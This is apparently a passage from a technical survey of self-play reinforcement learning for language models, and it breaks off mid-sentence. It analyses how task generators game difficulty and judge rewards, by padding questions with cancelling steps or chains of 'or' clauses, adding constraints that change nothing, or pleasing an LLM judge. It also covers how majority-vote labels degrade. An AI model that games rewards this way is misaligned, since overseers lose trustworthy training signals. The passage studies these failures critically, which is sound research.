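### Does the filter remove ambiguous questions?

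Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also acts as a quality check, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or its label is unreliable. The check catches flawed questions that produce many different answers. For example, if a question omits a number the learner needs, the learner may invent a different one on each attempt, and few of the answers will match.

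The lower limit of three matching answers doesn't work for F. If the learner's ten answers split between two values, at least five must match. Even with four values, at least three must match, so the limit can remove a question only if the learner gives at least five different answers.

The upper limit removes F only when most of the sampled answers happen to agree. If each reading is equally likely, eight or more answers agree about 11% of the time, so F passes the filter 89% of the time, as often as D does. The filter is also applied after a reward that favours even splits, so the generator may already have learned to write more questions like F.

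The test without the filter included questions with both high and low agreement, so the drop in scores could have come from wasted training on easy questions, bad labels, or both.

DiagEvo, a system by Wei, Ding and colleagues, adds a test that does address F. It keeps a question only if agreement is in the target band and the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With R-Zero's ten answers, splits of 5-5 and 6-4 would fail this rule and 7-3 would pass. F would then pass 23% of the time instead of 89%.

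The rule also rejects some useful questions. If five answers are correct and four share the same mistake, the lead is too small, even though training on the question might help correct that mistake.

In DiagEvo, adding the vote-lead test raised the mathematics average by 1.4 points over the band alone. On questions whose answers people had checked, the labels in round five were 72% accurate with the band alone and 75% accurate with the vote-lead test added. Both versions also used a separate language model that identified recurring errors and directed the generator towards them. With neither that model nor the vote-lead test, label accuracy fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five.

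### Why R-Zero gets worse after a few rounds

R-Zero's learners improve quickly at first and then decline. The next table gives mathematics scores for three sizes of Qwen3, followed by the accuracy of the majority-vote labels, which Huang and colleagues measured against Gemini's answers. Each round adds 15 training steps.

| Measure | Before training | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
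| Score, 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Score, 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Score, 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Label accuracy, 0.6B | | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Label accuracy, 1.7B | | 69.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| Label accuracy, 4B | | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The 0.6B model peaks at step 15. The 4B model peaks at step 45, then falls to 46.52 at step 60. All three models still score well above their starting points, and most of each model's improvement comes in the first round.

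A second measurement with the 4B model checked 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers. Label accuracy was 79% at step 15, 69% at step 30 and 63% at step 45. Both measurements show a steady decline, but they differ by 14 points at step 45, so the exact level is uncertain. Neither answer key is reliable for a question like F, because a model that gives one answer makes the question look as if it has one.

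The questions were also getting harder. The learner from step 15 answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but 47% of the third round's, according to GPT-4o. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that wrong majorities became much more common as difficulty increased. A generator that makes harder questions therefore tends to make the majority-vote labels less accurate.

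Wrong labels can also reinforce themselves. If five of ten answers are the same wrong answer and three are correct, training rewards the wrong answer and discourages the correct one. The wrong answer then gets more votes next time, which makes the label look more reliable.

GRPO gives each rewarded answer more weight when fewer answers earn the reward, so it most strongly reinforces answers that match a weak majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead.

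*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme example of this feedback, in which majority-vote training led a 1.7B model to answer "1" to almost every question. The model's training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. R-Zero's upper limit offers some protection against this because it excludes questions on which eight or more answers agree. But it excludes them whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so it can't correct an error once the learner is confident in it.

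Huang and colleagues don't think label errors are the main cause of R-Zero's decline. They point out that the 0.6B model starts to decline after step 15, when its labels are 70.6% accurate, while the 4B model keeps improving until step 45, when its labels are 48.8% accurate. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may be a more fundamental cause, since it can reduce variety and amplify a model's existing biases.

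The comparison rules out a single accuracy threshold for all model sizes, but small models may tolerate fewer errors. The comparison also depends on which labels trained which model. If the step-30 labels trained the model between steps 15 and 30, the 0.6B model's first small decline came from labels that were 53.4% accurate, not 70.6%. A run on the same generated questions with correct labels would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

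Keeping the generator and the learner separate helped. When one model played both roles, its score peaked at 47.31 at step 15 and fell to 43.89 by step 60. At step 15, its labels were already less accurate than those from separate models (63.4% compared with 71.0%). Huang and colleagues suggest a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Self-Questioning Language Models: a simpler reward

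In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use one model as both generator and learner, and give it only a prompt describing the topic. They considered asking the generator for an answer key, but both roles start with the same knowledge, so there is no reason to trust the generator's answer over the learner's. For arithmetic and algebra, they use majority vote instead.

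The learner answers each question four times and earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority vote. The generator earns 1 if two or three of the answers match, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different.

This rule favours F over D. If the two readings of F are equally likely, all four answers agree 12.5% of the time, so the generator earns the reward 87.5% of the time. If no two wrong answers to D match, the generator earns the reward only when the learner gets two or three answers right, which happens 62.5% of the time.

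For coding, the generator also writes five tests for each problem. The learner's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the generator earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. These rewards come from actually running the program, but nothing guarantees that the tests are right. If one test has the wrong expected output, a correct program passes only the other four, and the generator earns 1 because of its own mistake.

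Chen and colleagues tested 3B Qwen2.5 models on three-digit multiplication, linear equations and Codeforces programming problems. The table shows average test accuracy over three training runs. In the version with a format reward, the learner received a reward of 1 for putting its answer in the required format, even if the answer was wrong.

| Version | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
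|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Format reward only | 82.6% | 55.3% | not applicable |
| Generator never trained | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

The format reward alone produced 11.3 of the 16 points gained in linear equations but only 3.5 of the 15.7 gained in multiplication, so majority voting helped much more in multiplication. Training the generator added 1.4 points in multiplication, 3.7 in linear equations and 4.8 in coding. The linear equation and coding tests have only 100 and 123 problems, so the gains there amount to a few problems each.

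These are also each run's best test scores over 100 training steps. Choosing the best step makes the results look somewhat better than at a fixed stopping point, and it hides any later decline like R-Zero's.

One of the paper's sample questions shows how an error could enter the labels. After 20 steps, the generator produced the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ - 111, which equals about 235.69. The learner calculated 384 ÷ 104 as 3.69, dropped the decimal part and answered 235. If most attempts made the same mistake, majority voting would reward it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an error that the learner makes consistently.

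### Checking the questions instead of the answers

*Survive or Collapse* compares the effect of accurate rewards with the effect of a gate that controls which tasks enter the training data. Its set-up resembles Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, with one Qwen3-4B model in both roles. The gate, like Absolute Zero's check, admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the training data.

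The team also varied the basis for each role's reward. The learner was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched the one being scored. The generator earned 1-p, where p is the pass rate measured against either Python's output or the output the generator had claimed.

A repeat of the experiment used a small language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python tasks and 0.53 in the small language.

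| Gate | Generator's answer key | Learner's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python or interpreter | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Generator's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Generator's claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
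| Off | Generator's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python tasks, every run with the gate improved, while every run without it collapsed, even when the learner's reward was accurate. With the gate on, replacing correctness with agreement reduced performance by only 0.04.

The ungated runs failed in two ways. When agreement was rewarded, the learner's answers nearly always matched each other and were nearly always wrong within about 200 steps. When correctness was rewarded, the runs accumulated programs whose output could vary, for example because it depended on the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. These programs are the coding equivalent of F, and checking answers against the output of one execution can't make them useful.

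The small language is an exception to the finding that no reward is enough without the gate. Its expressions can't have more than one possible output, and both ungated runs that rewarded correctness stayed near their starting accuracy. The gated runs scored slightly higher, but the test had only 150 questions. Chance could explain that difference, but the collapse to 0.18 is much too large to be due to chance.

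Giving the generator an accurate answer key made the ungated Python run with agreement rewards collapse faster. The paper attributes this to the generator writing cleaner tasks, on which the learner could more easily settle on a shared wrong answer. In the small language, however, the run with the accurate key ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

The team then set the gate to admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. For both roles, the team used the versions of the rewards that didn't use Python's output.

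- At 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.
- Between 20% and 40%, test accuracy on output prediction fell from 0.651 to 0.004.
- At 70%, the average over a broader mix of tests fell below its starting value, from 0.316 to 0.305.

The broader average was less robust than it looks. It reached 0.619 with a fully closed gate but only 0.329 at 40%, just above its starting value. Almost all the improvement had therefore disappeared well before the 70% threshold. Testing on the same kind of task that the learner trains on revealed the problem earlier.

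The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the team kept the gate closed for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs. By step 450, test accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed closed. Yet admitting 5% from the beginning had barely lowered it. Either a late change does more damage, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, or results vary considerably between runs.

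A closed gate doesn't keep the learner improving indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the training data, and the learner stopped improving once it had exhausted the older tasks. Opening the gate slightly didn't fix this.

These results support using agreement as a reward when another check has removed unsuitable tasks. R-Zero has no such check, since its filter uses only the learner's votes, and a mathematics question in plain English can't be run twice to see whether its answer changes. Restricting questions to a format that allows at most one answer, such as fully bracketed arithmetic, would exclude F. But the small language already had that restriction, and its ungated runs still collapsed with agreement as the reward. Its gate also rejected expressions with no value, such as those that divide by zero, where the learner's votes can still agree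 on an answer.

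## Tasks of the right difficulty that teach nothing

A sound verifier and an accurate pass rate deal with impossible tasks, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, but not with tasks that are hard for a pointless reason. Needless complication lowers an easy task's pass rate without making the task exercise any skill the designer wants.

Task E is "What is 7 + 5?", and the learner always solves it. Suppose we add steps that cancel out, such as adding 38 and then subtracting 38, or multiplying by 4 and then dividing by 4. The answer is still 12, and a program can still check it. If the learner gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its pass rate over n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

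| Steps | Pass rate p | Tent | 4p(1-p) | Absolute Zero's reward | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 229 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The padded sum scores the same as task D with 69 steps and the same as task C with 229 steps. Exact regret doesn't help, because a perfect learner would always answer 12, so the best return is 1.

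The padded sum gives the learner some practice at keeping its place in a long list, and the learner may discover that the extra steps cancel. But it learns no new arithmetic, and once it has learned to cancel those steps, the generator can switch to another kind of padding.

Padding is also easy to write. A generator can add it to any question it can already produce, and can set the pass rate by changing the number of steps. The PROPEL task that calculated running totals only to return the sum of a list is an example of padding. A problem that needs a new idea is much harder to invent and brings the generator no more reward.

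### Self-Guided Self-Play: theorem proving with a judge

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that this kind of padding is why self-play between language models stops improving on long runs. They studied the problem in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, so the learner can't earn reward by agreeing with itself or by guessing.

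The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. Software had translated most of them into Lean from a collection of school, competition and undergraduate problems. The team first removed problems that other provers solved easily or that looked false. Each round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has four steps.

1. For each target that the learner has never proved, the generator reads the target and writes one related theorem, which should be simpler and useful for proving it.
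2. The learner makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third model, the Guide, scores each new theorem.
4. The learner trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half its attempts. The generator trains on the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward is the same as Absolute Zero's, except that theorems in the top 30% of the batch by pass rate also get 0. The generator, the learner and the Guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. The team briefly fine-tuned the Guide to follow the answer format, then left it unchanged.

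The Guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 or 1. Its score is

relevance + (2 - complexity) + (1 - redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0 whatever the other ratings are. The table below compares three theorems that the learner proves in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty reward is 0.75 for each. SGS later rescales the rewards within each batch, which doesn't change their order.

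| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with one plain conclusion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Plain, but unrelated to the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Useful, but with a tangled conclusion | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalises convoluted conclusions much more heavily than irrelevance. An unrelated theorem still scores over half as much as a useful one, so SGS relies largely on the generator's prompt to keep theorems relevant.

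### How the drift showed in the logs

Bailey and colleagues also ran the method without the Guide's score. After about 4 million model outputs, the generator began to produce many more theorems that the learner could sometimes prove. The learner had more usable theorems to train on than it did with the Guide, but it did no better on the targets.

Over 80% of the generated theorems now had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average generated conclusion had grown to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

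A chain of "or" clauses can add difficulty without adding content. Take the statement that, for any real number x, either x² ≥ 0, or x³ = 7, or x + 1 < x. The first clause is always true, so proving it proves the whole statement, and the other two only make it harder to see which clause to prove. A generator can keep adding clauses like these until the pass rate falls to the level that earns the most reward.

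In one example from the paper, generators with and without the Guide start from the same unproved target, a theorem about the sides of a shape. By round 195, the generator with the Guide was writing a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths. This is a sensible step because a proof of the target has to split into cases by which side is longer. The generator without the Guide wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

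The evidence for this drift came from the length and form of the theorems, and from a fixed set of targets that the generator couldn't change. Neither the pass rate nor the number of usable tasks reveals it.

### What each part of SGS contributed

To compare the versions, Bailey and colleagues measured the share of targets each had proved at least once, then fitted a curve to estimate where that share would level off with unlimited computing power.

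| Version | Share of targets proved | Theorems the generator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% | Similar in length and form to the targets |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% | More usable theorems, many of them long chains of alternatives |
| Generator never trained | Lower than without the Guide, but higher than with no generator | Fewer and fewer usable theorems as the learner mastered them |
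| No target in the prompt and no Guide | No better than with no generator | Plenty of hard theorems that didn't help with the targets |

The Guide's contribution is modest. When the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling for the full method varied by about 1.1%, and dropping the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is about as large as these changes. The full method's lead at every point in training is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the fit.

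Showing the generator an unproved target mattered more than the Guide did. The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than in the best run without a generator, where the learner trained only on the targets. Whether the 7% is relative or in percentage points, the version without the Guide achieved more than half of that improvement. The version with neither a target nor a Guide had the same difficulty reward but achieved none of the improvement, so rewarding difficulty alone did not raise the ceiling in this experiment.

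After about a million outputs, SGS also overtook *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a method designed for Lean. STP's generator starts from theorems the learner has already proved, while SGS starts from those it hasn't.

Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that SGS proved. As the learner got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target became suitable for training. This would happen if the theorems work as stepping stones, but also if the learner were getting better at everything, so it doesn't show that the theorems caused the success.

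The method works only if the learner keeps varying its answers. With CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the learner's proofs soon became nearly identical across attempts, and most theorems had a pass rate of 0 or 1. The generator then received almost no reward, and the result was essentially the same as CISPO without a generator.

After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter learner had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, could prove in four attempts each. The comparison favors the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds, trained on its successes, and got credit for any target it had ever proved. The large model had no training on these problems. The result shows that a small model can prove many problems on a fixed list if the run is long enough, but not that it is the better prover.

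A similar caution applies to the 1,346 targets that the learner never proved when it trained without a generator. SGS proved nearly 10% of them, but only after 8 million outputs, while the run that failed on them had 4 million. SGS made steady progress on these targets from the start, though, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole gain.

### CasePlay: medical questions that were half right and still poor

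*CasePlay* (2026) found the same mismatch in medicine. Its generator reads a published report of a patient's case and writes a multiple-choice question, which the learner must answer without seeing the report. For comparison, the researchers trained SPICE, the earlier system that writes questions about documents, on the same reports.

They collected the SPICE questions that the learner had answered correctly exactly half the time, which earn the highest possible reward under the tent, and sampled 5,000 of them. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked each question from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

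- whether answering it requires combining several clues,
- whether it requires several necessary steps of reasoning,
- whether the wrong options are plausible.

The researchers averaged the marks and rescaled them from 0 to 1. Of the sampled questions, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less. If a mark of 1 becomes a score of 0 and a mark of 5 becomes a score of 1, then a score of 0.6 is an average mark of 3.4. Even a mark of 3 for reasoning requires two genuine steps, so some of these questions were probably mediocre rather than useless.

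A training experiment gives better evidence that quality matters. The researchers built two training sets of matched size from the half-right questions, one chosen at random and one limited to questions that scored above 0.6. The learner's average over seven benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 63.5 with the random set and to 64.3 with the filtered set. Its answers became about 20% shorter with the random set and 30% longer with the filtered one. Both sets had the same measured difficulty, so difficulty alone can't explain the 0.8-point gap in the average, though the gap is small.

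CasePlay doesn't replace the difficulty reward. It keeps the tent and adds the rubric:

tent + 0.2 × (clue score + reasoning score + options score).

CasePlay first rescales each of the four parts by comparing the questions written about the same report. The marks in this formula come from the current learner, not from DeepSeek-V3.2. CasePlay adds the scores, whereas SGS multiplies them, so a poor question of the right difficulty can still earn a good reward in CasePlay.

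CasePlay also gives the generator a specific fact from the report for each question, which stops it from returning to the most obvious facts. The table shows the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 63.1 |
| SPICE | 63.7 |
| CasePlay, generator never trained | 63.2 |
| CasePlay without the rubric | 64.3 |
| CasePlay without chosen facts | 64.9 |
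| CasePlay | 66.2 |

The rubric added 1.9 points, slightly more than the chosen facts did. In repeated runs, CasePlay had the highest mean on every benchmark, but many of its confidence intervals overlapped with those of the other self-play methods.

This case is less clear-cut than Lean because the generator also supplies the answer key. The generator can read the report, which should make its key more reliable than a majority vote, but no program checks the key. Some of the questions with a pass rate of 0.5 may have had wrong or disputed answers.

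### Rewarding the structure of a problem

In some subjects, a program can measure the content of a problem directly. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn practical decisions, such as how much of each product to make, into equations that optimisation software can solve. Their method, OPT-Zero, uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both generator and learner. The generator writes a story, the mathematical model behind it and the code to solve it, but the learner sees only the story.

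The generator's reward is the product of three parts. The first is 0 if the software can't find a best solution, and 1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the generator's code gives the same answer as its mathematical model, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The third scores the structure of the problem between 0.2 and 1, using five weighted measures:

- the number of variables in use (25%),
- the number of distinct constraints (25%),
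- the average number of variables in each constraint (20%),
- the share of variables that appear in at least two constraints (15%),
- the share of constraints in the largest connected group, where two constraints connect if they have a variable in common (15%).

Unused variables reduce the score. The targets for the first three measures start at 5 variables, 5 constraints and 2 variables per constraint. After each round, they move towards the typical size of problems that the learner solves between 25% and 75% of the time, so difficulty still matters in OPT-Zero. The learner also attempts each new problem eight times before training, and the program discards any that the learner always or never solves.

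Jiang, Wu and colleagues report that this reward outperformed one based on the learner's solve rate. They had expected this, because the structural score gives a more detailed signal and needs no attempts by the learner.

They also compared the reward with a simpler one that was 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. This comparison measures the value of the graded score but doesn't test it against a solve rate.

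| Generator's reward | Average over six benchmarks | Share of all 1,492 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| 1 or 0 | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| Generator not trained | 75.1% | 84.3% |

Four extra problems on the smallest benchmark, which has only 42, account for about a third of the 4.9-point gap in the first column. The 3.4-point gap in the second column is less sensitive to small benchmarks.

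The structural score removes one obvious form of padding, since repeating a constraint lowers it. Other forms still pay. Suppose a factory makes two products with limited material and labour, which gives two variables and two constraints that each involve both. With the starting targets, the scores are as follows:

| Problem | Structural score |
|---|---|
| The factory problem | 0.70 |
| The same problem with each constraint written three times | 0.67 |
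| The same problem with an unrelated second factory added | 0.83 |
| Both factories, plus a limit on total output too high to matter | 0.95 |

The last constraint only connects the two halves, yet it raises the score by more than a tenth. The formula measures how the written constraints fit together but doesn't test whether removing one would change the answer.

Two of the sample problems in the paper contain constraints of this kind. In one from round 4, a delivery company has 100 units of a resource and can run at most 20 routes, each using between 1 and 4 units. Even 20 routes at 4 units each would use only 80 units, so the limit of 100 and all nine usage rates are irrelevant to the answer. In one from round 9, a city planner may choose at most two items from each of two separate groups that contain only two items each.

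Jiang, Wu and colleagues present these samples as evidence of growing sophistication. A few samples don't show how common the padding was, and a learner needs to practise turning stated limits into equations. But the check compares only the final objective value, so a learner that left out these limits would still be marked correct.

### Can a generator learn to please the judge?

A judge's score, like the probe's score in PROPEL, gives the generator another target to exploit.

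SGS shows no clear sign of this over about 200 rounds. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, and most of the rise in the generator's reward came from the difficulty part. The theorems also stayed close to the targets in length and in their use of "or". But the Guide is instructed to mark down complicated conclusions with many alternatives, so those two measures would stay close to the targets even if the generator had found a different way to pad its theorems. The share of targets proved is a more independent check, and it improved only slightly.

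The instructions also took human work. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated in a long trial run, identified their flaws and told the Guide to penalise them. The Guide therefore protects against the kinds of padding that people had already noticed. A different subject or a longer run might produce new kinds, and someone would have to read the output to find them. Their released code includes a script for each ablation, which makes longer runs easier to try.

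CasePlay gives more reason for concern because its rubric gives higher marks for more clues and more steps, which a generator can supply as padding. To prevent this, the judge is instructed to count only necessary steps and clues that aren't redundant, but it has to recognise which ones those are. Raising the rubric's weight to 0.2 increased the share of questions with mixed results from 27% to 38% and gave the best accuracy. Raising it further made the learner worse, because the questions became more complex and less suited to its ability.

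The judge also reads the generator's explanation of how to reach the answer. This helps the judge follow the intended reasoning, but a generator might get a high score by describing four careful steps for a question that the learner can answer from one obvious clue.

CasePlay checks the learner's marks against those of DeepSeek-V3.2. The correlation was 0.78 for clues, 0.75 for reasoning and 0.63 for the answer options. This agreement is reasonable, but both judges are language models using the same rubric, so they may miss the same flaws. Measuring agreement throughout training would be a more direct test, because it should fall if the generator is learning to exploit one particular judge. CasePlay reports only one figure for each criterion, which can't show whether agreement fell.

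Persuasive wording can't raise the score a task gets from a fixed formula like OPT-Zero's, but the factory example shows that a generator can satisfy the formula with constraints that have no effect. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose another approach that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. They treat theorems as points in a network, use the connections between generated theorems to measure the set's diversity, and choose new theorems that increase it. Their analysis rests on assumptions about the network and about what information the generator has about it.

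Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones will change as the learner improves. They suggest training the Guide on the learner's later results, for example by giving a high label to theorems whose targets the learner proves soon afterwards. The Guide would then predict progress, which some other methods reward directly.

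## Rewarding learning progress instead of difficulty

Difficulty is only a proxy for the designer's goal, which is a learner that gets better at problems that matter. A more direct approach is to reward the generator according to how much training on its tasks improves the learner's performance on a chosen set of reference problems.

Suppose there are 64 reference problems and the learner solves 10 of them. We train three copies of the learner, each on a different kind of question, and then test the copies on the same 64 problems. The results might look like this:

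| Training questions | Pass rate | Tent reward | Reference problems solved afterwards | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like D, with one step that often goes wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 3/64 ≈ 0.047 |
| Sums padded to 69 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Like F, with one reading as the answer key | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | -1/64 ≈ -0.016 |

The tent gives all three kinds the maximum reward, but the progress reward goes only to the first. The progress reward needs no special rule for tasks A, B and E, because training on them hardly changes the learner.

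The idea is much older than its use with language models. *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes an agent that invents tasks to maximise its expected learning progress. *AI-GAs* (2019) discusses designing environments so that a learner becomes good at one chosen task, and *DataEnvGym* (2024) rewards an agent that writes training data according to the student's performance after each round. The main obstacle is that measuring progress takes a training run, while estimating difficulty takes only a few attempts.

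*All Life is Problem Creation*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, applies the idea to mazes. Its generator is rewarded according to how much the learner improves on a target task. Before building a maze, the generator also receives information about how the learner behaves on a few diagnostic mazes, so it can focus on the learner's current weaknesses. Learners trained this way improved faster than learners trained directly on the target mazes, even though the generated mazes were unlike the target ones.

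### SOAR: training copies of the learner to measure the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure a language model's learning progress directly. Their method, SOAR, is meant for a learner stuck on problems too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator and the learner both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reference problems are competition mathematics problems from the MATH and HARP collections that the model failed in all 128 attempts. Half are used for training and half for the final test.

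Each round has five steps.

1. The generator writes four groups of 64 questions and supplies an answer to each. A program checks the format but not the mathematics.
2. For each group, four copies of the learner train on the questions for ten steps.
3. Each copy makes one attempt at 64 problems drawn from the hard training set.
4. The group's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the current learner. All 64 questions in the group receive this reward.
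5. The generator trains on the rewards, and the program discards the copies.

If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, SOAR replaces the current learner with a copy trained on the best group. Later groups then have to improve on that copy. A gain of 0.01 is less than one extra problem solved out of 64, so the rewards are very noisy, and SOAR averages them over four copies to compensate.

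The generator never sees the reference problems. It gets the same general prompt every round and learns about the target only through the rewards.

To test the questions, the team trained a fresh learner on the hard training problems and the questions that had led to promotions. The table shows the change in the share of held-out problems the learner solved at least once in 32 attempts, compared with training on the hard problems alone.

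| Version | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems alone, four times as many attempts | +2.8 points | not tested |
| The promoted learner itself | +8.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Fresh learner, hard problems and promotion questions | +9.3 points | +4.2 points |

On MATH, the generated questions roughly doubled the baseline of 9.6%. Most of the problems remained unsolved, and the success rate for a single attempt rose only from 0.5% to about 2%.

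The reference problems were also a little easier than 128 failures suggest. The untrained model solved roughly 8% of the MATH problems when it made 32 new attempts at each, which Sundaram and colleagues say is normal when sampling again. If the problems were all equally hard, 8% would mean one success in about 380 attempts, and training directly on them with 32 attempts per question would find a correct answer in only about one group in twelve. The generated questions helped the model learn despite how rarely it succeeded, but the experiment doesn't show that they can teach a model something it could never do.

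The headline results come from runs that reached several promotions, which favours the more successful runs. Questions sampled later from all four trained generators did about as well, so this selection probably doesn't explain the gain.

A modest number of real problems can replace the generated questions. The generated questions produced 75% of the improvement on MATH that came from adding its full training set of 6,750 problems, and 50% on HARP. But the team reports that 128 randomly chosen real problems worked about as well as the full set. SOAR is therefore most useful when fewer than a hundred problems of suitable difficulty are available.

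It also takes a lot of compute. A run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The published experiments use only a 3B model. Sundaram's *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* mentions newer results with an 8B model that follow the same trends, but gives no figures.

### Progress compared with difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues also trained generators on a difficulty reward, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The project's web page says this reward favours a pass rate of about 50%, but the formula in the paper is the one from Absolute Zero. With their 32 attempts per question, the expected reward under that formula is highest at a pass rate of about 11%.

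Learners did worse on questions from these generators, and the results varied more. With questions from one of the three generators, learners made little or no progress on any of the three test collections, while at least one of the others worked well. All four generators trained on progress led to similar learning curves.

The generators trained on difficulty had also lost most of their variety. The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. In sets of 128 questions, the untrained generator scored 34.9, those trained on difficulty scored 10.8, and those trained on progress scored 32.0 with MATH and 34.7 with HARP.

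This comparison puts the difficulty reward at a greater disadvantage than Absolute Zero does. No program checked the answer keys, so a question with a wrong key could earn a high reward if the learner occasionally made the same mistake. The team also averaged the difficulty reward over each group of 64 questions to match SOAR, although a pass rate can give every question its own reward. The result is good evidence for rewarding progress when there is no verifier, but weaker evidence against a difficulty reward that has one.

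The untrained generator was more competitive than it appears from these averages, because some learners trained on its questions did as well as those trained on SOAR's. Training the generator mainly made good results more reliable, which is useful when each test takes hours. On OlympiadBench, a third collection that wasn't used to train the generator, the difference between the two generators' results was less clear.

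### Questions with wrong answers

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, found that 63% of the promotion questions were well posed and only 32.8% had a fully correct answer. One sampled question, about the area of a one-metre path around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, has the correct answer of 50 square metres. Another gives 3 as the value of x in x³ - y³ = (2x + 3y)y², although this equation has two unknowns and doesn't determine x.

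The generators trained on difficulty produced questions with correct answers more often (55% of the time), but those questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck learner, varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers.

Another explanation is that many of the wrong answers in the key did little harm. If the learner never produces a given wrong answer, it isn't rewarded for that mistake, and the third of the questions with correct answers could account for most of the benefit. The learner also earned a small reward for putting any answer in the required format, so even a bad question gave it some practice at finishing. The format reward can't be the whole explanation, because questions from the untrained generator passed the same format check and worked less reliably. Training a learner on the promotion questions with corrected answers would help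 separate these explanations.

The finding also depends on short training. The promoted learners had trained on at most 256 generated questions. R-Zero's learners trained on thousands of questions with majority-vote labels, so errors had more opportunity to accumulate.

### CompassPlay: predicting the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* replaces SOAR's trial training runs with a calculation. It starts from the learner's loss on a problem with a known solution. The loss is lower when the learner gives that solution a higher probability. For each of the learner's weights, the gradient of the loss has one number that describes how the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step lowers the loss by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

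Let θ be the learner's weights, g the gradient for a generated task and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems. If the learner takes one step of size η on the generated task, its loss on the reference problems falls by

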